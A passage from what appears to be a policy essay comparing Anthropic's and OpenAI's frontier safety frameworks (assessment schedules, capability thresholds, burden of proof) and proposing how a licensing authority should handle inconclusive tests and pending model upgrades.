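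Anthropic would have gained little under this policy by splitting an upgrade into parts, because it compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, not the last one it had released. Moving the baseline after each assessment did no harm either, because growth determined only when to test, and the tests compared the model with fixed levels of dangerous capability.

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set a time limit of three months. Anthropic doubled it to six months in October 2024 because testing so often had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. A licensing authority that retested every exempt model each quarter could expect the same problem. The October revision also removed two numerical rules, one that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and one that required a sixfold safety buffer.

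Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level, allowing for foreseeable improvements after training. If it could not, it would treat the model as having reached that level, strengthen its safeguards and assess the model against the next level up. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed from the start to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

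Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since July, sets no compute threshold for a new assessment. The company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

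The new schedule produces regular public reports, but the growth trigger is vaguer than before because "significantly" has no number attached. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and staff can use an internal model before the company publishes its analysis. Anthropic still recommends that developers bear the burden of making a strong argument for safety, but it says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

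OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also relies on dates and judgement. Every six months, the company decides whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The first exception is reliable only if those tests can detect a material change in capabilities, because the company has no other way to know.

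OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a danger threshold because it could not rule out that they were. The question arose again in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of evaluations, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.

### Inconclusive tests and pending decisions

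In the invented example, 24 modifications cross the compute threshold, 6 of them dangerous. Suppose tests are inconclusive for a third of each group, or 2 dangerous and 6 harmless modifications. If the authority bears the burden of proof, all eight keep their exemption. If the owners bear it, all eight lose their exemption unless better tests are conclusive. Placing the burden on owners therefore leads to three needless licences for each dangerous modification caught, compared with five when the rule changes from "both" to "either".

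The law must also specify what owners may do while a new version is being tested. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, as long as the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. For models on an owner's servers, the least disruptive precaution is to keep selling the original version and hold back the new one until testing is finished. A power company can't do this once it has replaced its old boiler, but a model's owner has to preserve the original weights anyway. Customers therefore lose only the improvement, and only for a time.

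The same restriction should cover the owner's staff, apart from those doing the tests. As an exception, the owner should be able to release urgent security fixes at once and test afterwards. The authority also needs a deadline, since otherwise it could block an upgrade by not deciding. If the owner plans to publish the new weights, however, it must complete the tests first.
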